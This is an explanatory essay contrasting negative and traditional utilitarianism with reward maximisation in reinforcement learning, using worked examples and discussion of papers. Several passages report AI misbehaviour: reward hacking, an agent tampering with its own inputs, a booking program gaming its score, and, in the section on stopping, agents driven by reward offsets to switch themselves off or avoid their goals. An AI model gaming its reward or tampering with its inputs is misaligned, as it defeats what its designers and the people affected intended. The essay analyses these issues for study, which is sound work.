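# Minimising suffering instead of maximising expected reward as an ethical objective

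## The two objectives and where they come from

An ethical objective is a rule for ranking the things an agent could do, where the agent may be a person, an institution or a machine. One familiar objective is to produce as much benefit as possible, on balance, for everyone the agent's actions affect. A rival objective is to leave as little suffering as possible. The best-known moral theories that start from benefit and from suffering are traditional utilitarianism and negative utilitarianism, respectively. Engineers face a related problem when they build programs that learn by trial and error, because such a program needs a number to maximise and somebody has to decide what that number measures.

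Suppose a city council has money for only one project. It can open a swimming lake, which would give tens of thousands of residents some pleasant afternoons, though nobody suffers without it, or it can hire nurses to treat the severe pain of thirty people who are dying at home. If the council counts both pleasure and relief from suffering, it may well build the lake, provided enough people would swim there. If it counts only suffering, it will hire the nurses no matter how many people would swim.

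Both councils are comparing effects on well-being, which is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Philosophers disagree about whether well-being consists of pleasant experience, satisfied desires, or something wider. Here, "happiness" means whatever makes a life go well, and "suffering" means whatever makes it go badly. Knutsson (2017), in a paper on the main objection to negative utilitarianism, also uses "suffering" for all negative well-being. The word then covers everything from a mild headache to torture, which creates problems later.

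Neither council knows how its project would turn out. The usual way to handle that is to calculate an expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If one pleasant afternoon at the lake counts as one unit, and the lake gets 40,000 visits in a dry summer (probability 0.6) and 20,000 in a wet one (probability 0.4), its expected value is 0.6 × 40,000 + 0.4 × 20,000 = 32,000 units. The nurses would relieve 1,000 units of suffering for each of the thirty patients if the drugs work, which has probability 0.7, so their expected value is 0.7 × 30,000 = 21,000 units. The lake has the higher total benefit, but the nurses would relieve an expected 21,000 units of suffering and the lake none. With half as many visits, the lake would be worth 16,000 units and both councils would hire the nurses. These numbers are made up, and the hard part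 is deciding how many afternoons equal one patient's pain, which this example sets at a thousand.

Reward is the same sort of number, given to a machine. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning by trial and error, a program receives a reward after each step. Training pushes the program towards behaviour with a high expected reward, which is the sum of the rewards it may receive, each weighted by its probability. The designers choose what earns reward, and nothing in the mathematics requires them to base that choice on anyone's well-being.

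### Two criteria of rightness and their relatives

Knutsson states both theories as criteria of rightness, that is, as accounts of what makes an act right. In slightly plainer words than his:

- **Traditional utilitarianism:** an act is right if and only if no other available act would yield a greater sum of well-being, counting positive well-being minus negative well-being.
- **Negative utilitarianism:** an act is right if and only if no other available act would leave a smaller sum of negative well-being.

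Both criteria judge each act individually, by a total taken across everyone. Acts can tie, so more than one can be right. Neither criterion requires the agent to calculate these totals before every decision.

Knutsson notes that his argument is much the same whether one counts actual or expected results, but the difference matters more to someone who has to choose. If the council that maximises total well-being builds the lake, and the summer is wet and the drugs would have worked, its choice was wrong by actual results (20,000 units against 30,000) but right by expected results. Only expected results can guide a decision before it is made, so they are the ones to have in mind when writing an objective.

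The negative criterion above is the strong form, which gives happiness no weight. It belongs to a larger family of views called suffering-focused ethics. In a 2024 introduction, Knutsson and Vinding describe these views as giving foremost priority to reducing suffering, usually severe suffering rather than discomfort. They add that no sharp line separates these views from others.

Weak forms count both happiness and suffering but give suffering more weight. The simplest way is to multiply each unit of suffering by a weight, *w*, before comparing it with happiness. Setting *w* = 1 gives traditional utilitarianism. With *w* = 2, the nurses are worth 42,000 units, which is more than the lake. In this example, any weight above about 1.5 changes the decision.

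In lexical forms, the agent compares suffering first and considers happiness only to break a tie, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. Under a lexical threshold view, no amount of happiness can make up for suffering beyond a certain severity, but happiness can outweigh milder suffering. One proposal puts the threshold at the point where the sufferer would no longer agree to go on in exchange for anything later.

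Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, who distinguished sixteen kinds of negative utilitarianism in 1995, treated a view as weak if it gives happiness any weight at all. Lexical views are weak by that test, because they use happiness to break ties in suffering. But the label can mislead, because exact ties must be rare, so a lexical view will nearly always give the same answer as the strong one.

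The variants disagree about a stranger case, which Knutsson and Vinding take from the philosopher Thomas Hurka. Hurka imagines a choice between creating nothing and creating a world of billions of ecstatically happy people, one of whom has a brief toothache. The table sets his case beside the council's.

| View | Lake or nurses? | Happy billions and one toothache, or nothing? |
| --- | --- | --- |
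| Traditional utilitarianism | Lake | Happy billions |
| Weak negative, *w* = 2 | Nurses | Happy billions |
| Lexical threshold | Nurses, if the pain is past the threshold | Happy billions |
| Lexical | Nurses | Nothing |
| Strong negative | Nurses | Nothing |

Hurka calls the answer "nothing" absurd. Knutsson and Vinding doubt that we can learn much about priorities in this world from choices between whole worlds. Either way, the case doesn't undermine a view that reserves special priority for severe suffering, because no sensible threshold for severity would include a toothache.

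Every view in the table is consequentialist, meaning that the rightness of an act depends only on its outcome. Many suffering-focused views are not consequentialist. Some combine a central duty to minimise suffering with other duties and with rights that protect life and autonomy. In others, character traits such as patience or incorruptibility matter alongside good results. Still others apply the priority of reducing suffering only to politics and public policy, and leave people freer in private life.

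Ragnar Ohlsson's *The Moral Import of Evil* (1979), as Knutsson and Vinding report it, flatly prohibits benefiting people whose lives are already acceptable if doing so imposes death, unbearable suffering or degradation on someone else. A council that closed an existing pain clinic to pay for the lake would seem to break this norm. It is less clear that a council breaks it by never opening the clinic, since one can dispute whether the council imposed the untreated pain on the patients. A rule that adds up suffering treats the two cases alike, because the amount of pain is the same.

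### From Bentham to the present

The idea of a moral sum goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer. He opened *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) with the claim that nature has put mankind under "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure". His fourth chapter turns this into a procedure for legislators:

1. Take one person whom the act affects and value each pleasure and pain it produces, by intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time.
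2. Include the later pleasures and pains that follow from those first ones.
3. Add up the pleasures on one side and the pains on the other, and take the balance.
4. Repeat for everyone whose interests are at stake, and take the balance of the balances.

Bentham lists certainty, which corresponds to probability, among the things that make a pleasure or pain count for more or less. This is close to expected value, though he gives no rule for multiplying by it. He gives pains no extra weight for being pains, and enough pleasure can cancel any amount of pain. He treated the full calculation as a standard to keep in view and did not expect anyone to carry it out before each moral judgement or law.

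Karl Popper rejected the symmetry between happiness and suffering. In two endnotes to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he suggests replacing the formula "Maximize happiness" with "Minimize suffering", arguing that suffering makes a direct appeal for help and the wish for more happiness does not. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the rise of fascism, including in his native Austria, and the war that followed prompted him to begin the book.

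In those notes, Popper offers his formula as one fundamental principle of public policy, "admittedly not the only one", alongside tolerance for the tolerant and resistance to tyranny. He also wants unavoidable suffering, such as hunger in a time of shortage, to be shared as equally as possible. Minimising total suffering does not ensure this, because the total can be the same whether a hundred people go a little hungry or one person starves. By Knutsson's criterion, then, Popper was not a negative utilitarian.

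R. N. Smart named the view in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), a two-page reply to Popper, and objected that it would require a ruler with a weapon that could painlessly destroy the human race to use it. Smart granted that his example "does not quite work as it stands" against Popper, who could fall back on his two other principles. But he thought those principles rested on further reasons, such as the misery that tyranny leads to in the long run, and that anyone who took the negative principle seriously would let it override them. So philosophers since 1958 have largely argued about a theory that Smart built by taking Popper's principle of policy and asking what would follow if nothing else mattered.

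Knutsson traces the objection to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it before Smart, in 1955, against his own view that no good can counterbalance certain evils. That view looks much like what later writers call a lexical threshold.

For a long time, most published discussions of the theory sought to refute it. Knutsson's list of philosophers who have endorsed Smart's objection runs from Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, to Toby Ord in 2013 and Torbjörn Tännsjö in 2015. The wider family of theories also had defenders, including Ohlsson and Jamie Mayerfeld, whose *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* appeared in 1999. Sympathetic writing has grown a good deal since then. Most of the works in Knutsson and Vinding's bibliography date from after 2000, although Knutsson and Vinding wrote a fair share of them, so a fairly small group of writers is behind much of this revival. The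 underlying concern is far older. Knutsson and Vinding point to Shantideva, an eighth-century Buddhist philosopher, who argued that we should "dispel the pains of all".

### Why a defender of rights may reject both

A right is a claim that one person holds against others to be treated in a certain way, or to be left alone, even when ignoring the claim would do more good overall. Knutsson mentions a stock example used against utilitarianism, in which a sheriff can prevent riots by framing and executing an innocent man. Traditional utilitarianism implies that the execution is right if the riots would destroy enough happiness, and negative utilitarianism implies the same if they would cause enough suffering. A rights theorist objects to both because they treat the man's claim not to be killed as a factor to weigh against what the rioters might do, rather than as a limit on what the sheriff may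 do to him. Philosophers call such a limit a side constraint. Changing the weight on suffering does not answer this objection, because the rights theorist denies that any total can settle whether the execution is right.

### Three contrasts that people run together

The phrase "minimise suffering instead of maximising reward" combines three different contrasts, and people often mistake an argument about one for an argument about another.

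An agent that minimises expected cost behaves the same as one that maximises expected reward when the reward is the negative of the cost. If the reward is minus one for every unit of suffering, a reward-maximising council hires the nurses and rejects the lake, because the lake's pleasures no longer count. Popper thought that negative wording makes ethical demands clearer, and perhaps it does, but the wording alone never changes which action ranks highest.

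**Happiness versus suffering.** This disagreement is moral, because two people can agree on every fact about the lake and the nurses, and on every probability, and still disagree about what goes into the sum and at what weight. Bentham's procedure needs a single scale on which enough pleasure cancels a given pain. Popper denied that such a scale exists from the moral point of view, and above all that one person's pleasure can outweigh another's pain.

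An agent's reward may not measure the welfare of those its actions affect. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill insists that the standard is "not the agent's own happiness, but that of all concerned", and he wants its benefits to reach all sentient creatures as far as possible. Negative utilitarians agree with him that the welfare of everyone affected is what matters. A hospital booking program that earns a point for each completed appointment, for example, can score very well by filling the calendar with quick check-ups while patients in pain wait for the long appointments they need. Traditional and negative utilitarians have equal reason to object, since the points don't measure anyone's well-being. Maximising expected reward amounts to traditional utilitarianism only when the designers have made the reward equal to the summed well-being of everyone affected, which is very hard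 to do with a number that the program receives after each step. Penalising signs of suffering doesn't solve the problem either. A program that loses a point for every complaint about pain scores better when complaining gets harder, even though the patients hurt as much as before.

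## Writing the objective as a formula

A reinforcement learner follows a policy, written π, which is a rule that fixes the action it takes in every situation it might meet. To compare policies, a designer needs a single number for each, and the usual choice is the expected discounted reward:

R(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

E stands for the expected value when the agent follows π, and r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ (the Greek letter gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes now, 9 one step later and about 3.5 ten steps later.

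A designer who thinks in costs writes the same formula with a cost c at each step, and looks for the policy that makes the total smallest:

C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

If the reward at every step is minus the cost, r = −c, the minus sign factors out of the sum, so R(π) = −C(π) for every policy. Maximising R therefore ranks all policies the same way as minimising C, and the change of sign makes no ethical difference. For example, a council that minimises cost, defined as suffering minus pleasure, still builds the swimming lake.

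### Four people and three policies

The ethics enters when someone decides what r or c measures. Write hᵢ for the happiness of person i at a given step and sᵢ for that person's suffering, both zero or more. The two theories then give these rewards:

- **Traditional utilitarianism:** r = the sum of (hᵢ − sᵢ) over everyone affected.
- **Strong negative utilitarianism:** r = minus the sum of sᵢ over everyone affected.

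The second formula has no h, so no gain can raise the score. Because suffering can't fall below zero, the best possible score is zero, whereas the traditional score has no upper limit. Both formulas sum over those the agent acts upon. This is also a moral choice, since a designer could just as easily reward an agent for one favoured person's gains.

Suppose an agent must choose among three policies that affect four people. Three of the people gain and the fourth suffers. Under policy C, the agent does nothing.

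| Policy | Gains of the three | Suffering of the fourth | Net total | Suffering minimiser's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 9 | 21 | −9 |
| B | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 | 1 | 8 | −1 |
| C (do nothing) | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 4 | 2 | −4 |

An agent that maximises the net total picks A, and one that minimises suffering picks B. The minimiser also ranks doing nothing above A. Neither agent would choose C over B, because under B the three gain more and the fourth suffers less. The choice between A and B depends on whether 7 extra units for each of three people can justify 8 extra units of suffering for the fourth.

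Under another policy, D, nobody suffers and nobody gains anything. D scores zero, so the minimiser chooses D over B, and three people lose 3 units each to spare the fourth one unit. People who object to this choice are objecting to the omission of h from the formula.

Choosing the discount factor γ is also an ethical decision, because it sets how much later suffering counts. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) explains discounting using company profits: a dollar today can earn interest, so it is worth more than a dollar next year. This reasoning does not apply to pain, which earns no interest. Suppose the suffering under A arrives 21 steps after the suffering under B. With γ = 0.9, A's 9 units count as about 0.98, less than B's single unit, so the suffering minimiser switches to A. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite, but that mathematical convenience is no reason to care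 less about later pain. A designer who thinks pain matters equally whenever it occurs can set γ = 1 and add up the suffering over a fixed number of steps.

### When the agent can stop

So far every policy has run for the same length of time. Many agents can end a process early by finishing a task or switching themselves off, and then the position of the zero point matters.

Suppose an agent has ten periods left, each with 1 unit of suffering and so a reward of −1, with no discounting. Continuing scores −10 and stopping scores 0, so the agent stops. Adding 2 to each period's reward turns −1 into +1. Continuing now scores 10 and stopping still scores 0, so the agent continues, although each period contains as much suffering as before.

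With a fixed horizon, the shift does not change how policies rank. The total covers all ten periods whatever the agent does, so the idle periods after a stop also get the extra 2.

| Reward rule | Continue | Stop | The agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 for each period that runs | −10 | 0 | stops |
| Add 2 to each period that runs | +10 | 0 | continues |
| Add 2 to all ten periods, running or idle | +10 | +20 | stops |

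*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives the general rule that adding a constant to the reward at each step leaves the best policies unchanged if all possible continuations from a given situation have the same number of steps. If the lengths differ, the best policy can change completely. For example, an agent that loses a point per step until it reaches a goal will hurry there. If two points are added to each step's reward, the agent gains a point per step instead, and its best policy is to avoid the goal.

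The extra 2 amounts to a claim that each period the process runs is worth 2 units in itself, so it is more than a change of units. A traditional utilitarian may have grounds for that claim if people are happy during those periods, but someone who has left gains out of the objective does not. Without the extra 2, continuing can never be better than stopping, because every period adds either some suffering or none.

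Designers can also add the constant by accident. They often fit a reward to people's comparisons between stretches of an agent's behaviour, and such comparisons can leave the constant undetermined. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that an arbitrary feature of the fit may then determine whether ending the task is desirable. The paper proposes treating the task as endless, so that after finishing it the agent stays in a final state and collects 0 for ever. Even in processes that really are endless, a constant can make the best policy harder to learn, although it doesn't change which policy is best. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) found that shifting the rewards by a constant made standard discounted methods perform much worse but made no difference to methods that first subtract the average reward.

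*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates a safe way to add rewards from a 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng and colleagues. The designer gives each situation a number, called its potential, and at each step adds γ times the new situation's potential and subtracts the old one's. If the potential is zero wherever the process ends, these additions cancel over a whole run, except for a starting term that is the same for every policy. In the ten-period example, the bonus of 2 corresponds to a potential of −2 for every period still to come. An agent that stops at once goes from a potential of −20 to 0, so it has to receive 20, as in the last row of the table. If the designer gives the bonus only while the process runs, the agent doesn't receive this 20.

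In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a version of this for an idealised agent. They start with AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of a general reinforcement learner, which considers every environment a computer could simulate and gives simpler ones more weight. No computer could run it exactly. AIXI's probabilities for what it will observe next can add up to less than 1, and Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's probability of death, after which it observes nothing and takes no action. If the probabilities add up to 0.95, the agent has a 5% chance of dying at that step.

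Their theorems on stopping are these:

- Death in this sense has the same value to the agent as a permanent state with a reward of 0, because a missing future adds nothing to the sum.
- If rewards are never negative, an agent that knows its true environment avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death.
- If every reward is negative, the same agent takes such an action whenever one is available.

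The last two proofs rely on certain death being worth exactly 0. With non-negative rewards, some other action is worth more than 0 (Martin and colleagues exclude cases where every action is worth 0). With negative rewards, every other action is worth less than 0. Shifting the rewards from the range 0 to 1 down to the range −1 to 0 therefore turns death from the worst outcome into the best, although the gaps between rewards stay the same. Designers can prevent this by adding an explicit death state and choosing its reward.

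A suffering minimiser's rewards lie in the lower range. However, the last theorem requires every reward to be strictly below zero. If the agent can bring about a lasting state without suffering, that state scores the same as death.

The results are also less clear-cut when the agent has to learn. AIXI can never observe its own death, and every step it survives is evidence that its environment is safe, so its estimated risk on the path it takes falls towards zero even if the true risk doesn't. It may still assign a high probability of death to actions it has never tried. Martin and colleagues warn that agents people can build may behave differently. They tentatively suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety device, since a machine with such rewards would destroy itself once it became capable of doing so, but they concede that a suicidal agent is also a safety risk.

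A small example shows how serious that risk could be. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an environment with two actions. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time it is taken, the process has a one-half chance of ending before the payment arrives. The first reward has a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1, while always taking action 2 is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3, so a reward maximiser takes the safe action even though it pays half as much.

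If the payments are costs instead, the totals are still 1 and 2/3, but an agent that minimises cost prefers 2/3. It chooses the action that does twice as much damage per step, because that action will probably end the count soon.

If the costs are other beings' suffering, it is a mistake to stop counting them when the agent stops, because the suffering doesn't stop with it. Suppose the ten periods at cost 1 are ten periods of a patient's pain, and the pain goes on after the machine switches itself off. Stopping then costs 10, the same as doing nothing. If the machine can halve the pain by continuing to run, the cost falls to 5, so continuing is better. The designer can correct the mistake by adding up costs across the world for a set time, whether or not the agent is still running. This correction doesn't help when stopping the process means killing the beings who are suffering, as in Smart's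 objection about painlessly killing everyone.

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that AIXI's missing probability has much to do with death, and know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. They suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. One way to act under ignorance is to assume the worst continuation, which for an agent whose rewards are all negative means the lowest possible reward at every step. Such an agent would have reason to avoid the missing probability. This is a fair challenge to the 2016 interpretation of AIXI, but the ten-period example doesn't depend on that interpretation, because any agent that can stop and scores zero afterwards faces the same choice.

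### Does maximising reward make a machine a utilitarian?

Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that a reinforcement learner is "akin to a hedonistic act utilitarian". An act utilitarian judges each act by whether it produces the most utility, and a hedonistic one takes utility to be pleasure minus pain. On Roff's account, the learner and the utilitarian both judge a present action by the value they expect to follow from it. Neither sets its own standard of good, since the learner can't redefine its reward and the utilitarian's opinion doesn't determine what is good. Both use an immediate signal, reward for the learner and pleasure or pain for the utilitarian, as a guide to longer-term value. A policy, which links situations to actions, also looks a lot like utilitarianism used as a decision procedure.

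Roff then matches known failures of learning systems with old objections to utilitarianism. In reward hacking, an agent collects reward in a way its designers never intended. She compares this to Bentham's remark that pushpin, a simple game, is as good as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. She compares an agent that tampers with its own inputs to Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user the best feelings possible.

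One way to test the comparison is to give four learners different rewards and let them choose from the table of policies:

| What the learner receives | Policy it picks |
| --- | --- |
| The net total for all four people | A |
| The gains of one of the three winners | A |
| Minus the suffering of the fourth person | B |
| One point per unit of suffering | A |

All four maximise expected reward. Only the first follows traditional utilitarianism, and the last is a torturer that happens to agree with it in this case. So the choice of reward, rather than the maximising, determines the moral theory.

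Some of Roff's examples show the gap. In one, an act utilitarian jumps a queue because it will bring her more pleasure, and ignores the people behind her. That is egoism, and Roff notes that utilitarianism is not an egoist doctrine. A utilitarian who could relieve other people's pain would also have to stay out of the experience machine. Even the word "act" is imprecise, because the learner compares whole policies, and the value of its current action depends on what it will do later.

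Roff grants that the two differ. The learner has no moral feelings, isn't social by nature, and picks up whatever correlates with reward, without reference to the overall goal. She also anticipates the objection that "utility" means different things in ethics and mathematics, and answers that the mathematical notion came from Bentham through economics. The history is right, but a common origin doesn't give two concepts the same meaning. In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 theory, utilities are whatever numbers reproduce someone's ranking of outcomes, and that ranking can be based on anything.

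She is still right to warn, as a practical matter, that choosing a reward is a moral choice and that an instruction to maximise it has no natural stopping point. One of her remedies is a form of satiation, a signal that the agent has "had enough" reward. A suffering minimiser has a built-in stopping point at zero, but until the world contains no suffering, it will keep maximising like any other learner.

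### What a utility function can express

Five years before Roff, Hibbard argued that an agent can maximise a number and still follow rules. He starts by claiming that any complete and transitive ranking of a countable set of outcomes has a utility function that reproduces it. A ranking is complete if, for any two outcomes, it puts one above the other or treats them as equal. It is transitive if X ranks above Z whenever X ranks above Y and Y above Z. A set is countable if its members can be numbered first, second, third and so on.

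One way to build such a function is to list the outcomes in any order and give the first a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. The utility of an outcome is the sum of the weights of all outcomes ranked below it. A higher-ranked outcome always has greater utility than a lower-ranked one, because its sum includes every weight in the lower outcome's sum plus the lower outcome's own weight. The policies rank B, C, A from least to most suffering. Listing them in the order A, B, C gives utilities of 5/8 for B, 1/2 for C and 0 for A.

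Hibbard treats an outcome as the whole history of what the agent has done and observed, so its utility can depend on how a result came about. The designer can therefore include rules by lowering a history's utility according to how many rules the agent broke and how serious the breaches were. Policy A, for example, breaks a rule against leaving anyone worse off than if the agent had done nothing, because the fourth person suffers 9 instead of 4. If a breach scores −1 and everything else scores 0, the maximiser avoids A even though it has the largest net total.

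Hibbard uses numbers mainly because rules conflict. He imagines a robot with one rule against harming humans and another against letting them come to harm. The robot sees a hitman about to shoot someone. Hibbard assigns values to nine outcomes, in which each man ends up dead, wounded or unhurt, and multiplies them by made-up probabilities. Shooting the hitman scores 0.764 and holding fire scores 0.36, so the robot shoots.

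Hibbard presents this as a case for utilitarian ethics in AI, but his argument undermines that label. A function that scores breaches of rules doesn't add up anyone's well-being, so by Knutsson's criteria it is neither traditional nor negative utilitarianism. We also learn less about a machine's ethics from knowing that it has a utility function when such functions can express more ethical systems.

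The claim about rankings is mathematically sound, but a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine what to do under risk. If the policies are relisted in the order C, A, B, the same method gives B a utility of 3/4, C 1/4 and A 0. Suppose an agent must choose between C and a coin flip between A and B. Under the first set of numbers, the flip has an expected utility of 5/16, less than C's 1/2. Under the second, it has 3/8, more than C's 1/4, so the agent's choice changes even though the ranking doesn't. An agent that minimises expected suffering chooses C, because the flip has an expected suffering of 5 and C has 4, but it needs the amounts as well as the order to work that out.

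Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed what it takes for expected utility to match someone's preferences between gambles. Besides completeness and transitivity, the preferences must satisfy two more conditions:

- **Continuity:** if one outcome is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
- **Independence:** someone who prefers X to Y also prefers a gamble containing X to the same gamble with Y in its place.

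Hibbard replies that an agent can still make decisions without these conditions, though its choices may shift in unintuitive ways as probabilities change. He also notes that if the designer derives preferences between gambles from the utilities, those preferences automatically satisfy both conditions. That is true, but the designer must then accept whatever attitude to risk the utilities imply.

Some plausible rules about risk can't be written as maximising expected reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out which goals can be, and one of its problem cases is a goal with a limit attached. Suppose a designer comparing the policies in the table wants the largest expected gains, provided that expected suffering stays at or below 5. Policy A is over the limit, so B ranks above A. But a coin flip between A and B has expected suffering of exactly 5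 and expected gains of 19.5, against B's 9, so the flip ranks above B. No reward function can produce this order, because the expected reward of the flip lies halfway between A's and B's and can't exceed both.

One could conclude that the designer's limit is irrational, since it permits A on a coin toss and forbids it outright. Perhaps it is, but then the argument rests on independence, and "any complete and transitive ranking" no longer does the work. (Lexical priority can cause a further problem, because on a continuous scale of suffering and happiness no single number can represent it.)

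Completeness can also be disputed. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single reward can encode only goals for which any two outcomes can be compared. Hibbard defends completeness by arguing that societies make such comparisons all the time, as when they decide how much to spend on one person's health care, and that if we don't give powerful AI systems our complete preferences, some non-human process will fill the gaps. That is a good reason to make the decisions ourselves, but it doesn't show that a correct ranking exists, because people can be forced to choose between two outcomes without thinking that either is better or that they are equal.

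Moving from whole histories to a reward at each step is also difficult in practice. Bowling and colleagues note that a designer can always set the reward at each step to the resulting change in utility, so that the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But this requires remembering the entire history, because whether an action at step 50 breaks a promise may depend on what the agent said at step 3. Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition to get a reward that depends only on the latest step. The condition is roughly that putting the same step in front of two histories may shrink the difference in value between them but can't reverse it. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) likewise finds that a plain sum of rewards is enough only when preferences meet an extra condition, additivity.

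Bowling and colleagues prove that if a goal meets all five conditions, its per-step reward is unique up to a positive scale factor. A designer can therefore double every reward without changing the goal, but adding 2 to the reward in every period may change it.

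## Deciding what counts as a cost and who bears it

A suffering minimiser's formula adds up the suffering sᵢ of each affected person i. It doesn't specify what sᵢ measures or who counts as affected. A designer can also choose to minimise something else, such as harm, which may change the best policy.

### Four candidate costs

The narrowest option is to count only unpleasant experience as a cost. *Pragmatically reframing ethics*, a paper that builds an ethical framework around the capacity to suffer, defines suffering as an unpleasant experience that someone undergoes involuntarily and wants to be rid of. By this definition, a runner's aching legs in a race she chose to enter matter less than the same ache in someone who can't stop. Someone who calmly accepts a situation he can't change may not be suffering, because it doesn't feel bad to him. The philosopher Jennifer Corns has proposed defining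 suffering as significantly disrupted agency instead. The paper replies that a cluster headache causes suffering partly because the patient can't stop it and partly because of the pain itself.

Counting frustrated preferences as costs includes more than suffering, because a preference can be frustrated without affecting anyone's experience. Suppose a carer steals the savings that an old man wanted to leave to his daughter. He never finds out, and he has enough left to live comfortably. He feels no worse, but he doesn't get what he wanted. Counting preferences has its own problems, since people want some things only because they hold false beliefs, and an agent can reduce frustration by persuading people to want less. Philosophers also disagree about whether satisfying a preference adds any value. Christoph Fehige thinks that having a satisfied preference is no better than having no preference.

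It is harder to talk people out of their needs. A child with an undetected vitamin deficiency may feel fine and have no wishes about vitamins, but she needs them anyway, and a blood test can show it. Somebody has to write the list of needs, though, and adults sometimes refuse things that are on it. (Matti Häyry has built a version of negative utilitarianism on needs, including a need for autonomy.)

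Harm is the amount by which an action leaves someone worse off than a stated baseline would have. The other three candidates are still needed to define "worse off". For example, the carer harmed the old man if preferences matter, but not if only experience does.

### Whether death is a cost

A painless death adds no unpleasant experience for the person who dies, so an objective that counts only experience has nothing to count against it except any fear beforehand and the grief of others. *Pragmatically reframing ethics* broadly accepts this. It denies that extending existence is inherently urgent, except where failing to do so creates suffering. It also uses the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's term "existence bias" for our tendency to do almost anything to stay alive.

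Calling a wish a bias doesn't show that the wish is mistaken. On a preference view, killing someone who wants to live may frustrate her strongest preference. On a comparative view of harm, most deaths are also costs, because people are worse off without the good years they would have had. If someone's remaining years would have been bad enough, her death is a benefit on the same view.

The choice makes a large difference to health statistics. The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, adds the years people lose to early death to the years they live with illness or disability, weighted by severity. *Pragmatically reframing ethics* discusses a proposed alternative that weights years by the intensity of suffering, and suggests leaving out the years of life lost. Suppose a fatal disease kills 1,000 people painlessly, forty years early, and a painful one leaves 1,000 people ill for ten years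 with a severity weight of 0.5. The fatal disease accounts for 40,000 DALYs and the painful one for 5,000. Without the years of life lost, the fatal disease's total falls to zero, and a health service that could prevent only one of the diseases would prevent the painful one. Counting grief would raise the fatal disease's total, but probably not to the level of the painful one's.

A designer who wants death to count in itself must assign it a penalty. If the penalty is fixed per death, an agent can avoid it permanently only by preventing births, because everyone who is born dies once. Penalising the years lost before a reference age reduces this problem, since a person who reaches that age adds no penalty, but someone has to choose the age.

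### Who belongs in the sum

If the council choosing between the lake and the nurses counts everyone's suffering, the dying patients' pain counts against the lake, even though the council did nothing to cause it. If it instead counts harm, and the baseline is to leave the money unspent, neither project harms anyone, so the patients are included in the sum but each adds zero. A harm minimiser then has no reason to prefer the nurses to the lake, or either of them to doing nothing.

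It is hard to know which animals can suffer. *Pragmatically reframing ethics* holds that suffering matters whatever the species, place or time, and treats similarity to human anatomy and physiology as evidence that an animal can suffer. Octopuses show strong signs of sentience in their behaviour and physiology. Oysters are also molluscs, but they have much simpler nervous systems, and it is unclear whether they are sentient. Avoiding damage is weak evidence of suffering, because people pull their hands off a hot burner before they feel the pain.

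One could handle the doubt by multiplying the possible suffering by its probability. Suppose a farm raises ten billion insects, there is a one in a hundred chance that they suffer, and if they do, each suffers a thousandth of a unit. The expected total is 10,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 100,000 units, nearly five times the 21,000 that the nurses would be expected to relieve. Nobody has measured the probability or the suffering per insect, and if either figure were ten times too high, the comparison would reverse. The paper recommends precaution in doubtful cases, but this also requires deciding how much doubt is enough.

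Counting animals also brings in suffering that no human causes, such as that from disease and predation in the wild. A suffering minimiser has to count this suffering and ask whether it can be reduced, but a harm minimiser whose baseline is doing nothing doesn't have to intervene.

Harm is difficult to measure for future people whose birth depends on the decision. They never exist under the baseline, so there may be no level of well-being to compare theirs with. A sum of suffering doesn't require this comparison and includes their pain like anyone else's.

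The agent itself may also suffer. A human agent's pain counts the same as everyone else's, as it did for Mill. A program's penalties are numbers, and their presence doesn't show that anything feels them. *Pragmatically reframing ethics* finds little reason to rule out sentience in non-biological systems, expresses uncertainty about whether present digital computers are capable of it, and calls a moratorium on building possibly conscious systems sensible. If a designer did include the program's own suffering, the program's reports would be as poor a measure of it as the number of complaints is of patients' pain.

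### Minimising harm and minimising suffering

The four-person example shows how the two objectives can differ. Under policy C the agent does nothing, so C is a natural baseline for measuring harm. Policy A raises the fourth person's suffering from 4 to 9, a harm of 5. Policy B lowers it to 1 and leaves the other three slightly better off, so it harms no one. C, as the baseline, also harms no one. A harm minimiser is therefore indifferent between B and C, although B leaves 1 unit of suffering and C leaves 4.

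The suffering minimiser ranks policy D first because nobody suffers under it, though nobody gains either. Compared with C, however, D deprives three people of 2 units of happiness each, for a total harm of 6, which is more than the harm under A.

| Policy | Suffering left | Harm, baseline C | Harm, baseline B | Harm, baseline A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
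| C (do nothing) | 4 | 0 | 6 | 24 |
| D | 0 | 6 | 9 | 30 |

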